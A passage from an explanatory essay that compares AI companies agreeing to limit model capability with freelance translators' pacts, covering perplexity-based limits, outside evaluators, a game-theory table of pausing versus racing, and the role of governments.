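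Kaplan values perplexity as a research tool but thinks it has drawbacks as the basis for a limit, which a complete set of rules would have to make up for. It measures a model after the first stage of training and does not account for reinforcement learning, the later stage in which the model learns to write code and solve science problems. A company might stay within a limit on perplexity and still make its models more capable through extra reinforcement learning, much as translators who agreed to work only thirty hours a week could still produce more by each buying a faster tool.

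Outside checking is a little further along. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes the company's plan to give independent evaluators about as much access as its own risk assessment teams have. The evaluators would verify safety practices, report incidents and monitor measures such as how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. Such evaluators could help enforce a limit on capability if AI companies ever agreed on one. But the plan is voluntary, so Anthropic could drop it if it became too burdensome.

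### A few firms or thousands of freelancers?

A few companies should be able to reach an agreement more easily than thousands of freelancers. The companies' leaders know one another and can let inspectors into their offices, while nobody can watch every translator's laptop. A large company can also lose some revenue for a few months without leaving anyone unable to pay rent. If each member of a group independently had a 95% chance of keeping a promise, the chance that every member kept it would be 77% for five companies and less than 1% for a hundred translators.

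But five translators who broke a pact could do only a small part of the work that the other 95 turned down, whereas one AI company that broke a pact could build the system that the others had agreed not to build. Like the ten voice actors whom a single licensed clone would replace, the companies need almost perfect compliance, and the rewards for cheating may be enormous.

Whether a conditional promise is enough depends on what a company would do if its rival stopped. The values in this table are invented.

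| Value to a company of | If its rival pauses | If its rival carries on |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing | 10 | 0 |
| Carrying on, if it mainly fears the technology | 8 | 4 |
| Carrying on, if it mainly wants to win | 14 | 4 |

The fearful company does better by pausing if it thinks the chance that its rival will pause too is more than two-thirds. Inspections could give it that confidence, and Anthropic's promise makes sense for a company like this. The company that wants to win does better by carrying on, whatever its rival does. Inspections would only assure it that it was ahead, so it would pause only if breaking the agreement brought a penalty worth more than 4. Outsiders can't easily tell which kind a company is, and both kinds have reason to talk like the fearful one.

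The agreement would also have to include every company near the frontier, and Anthropic has said that a meaningful slowdown would need several of them, in more than one country. The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* predicts that OpenAI will discover how hard it is to get them all to agree. Freelancers face a similar problem, since an agency can send its work abroad, but a translator abroad who takes that work doesn't endanger the others.

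Governments could impose the penalties that companies can't impose on one another. They would also have to keep a few large companies from using a pact to limit AI to protect their profits. OpenAI credits competition with giving people choice and helping to prevent concentrated power. The American interpreters lost their minimum rates because they were competitors who had agreed on terms. A handful of AI companies could do the public far more harm if they agreed on the wrong terms.
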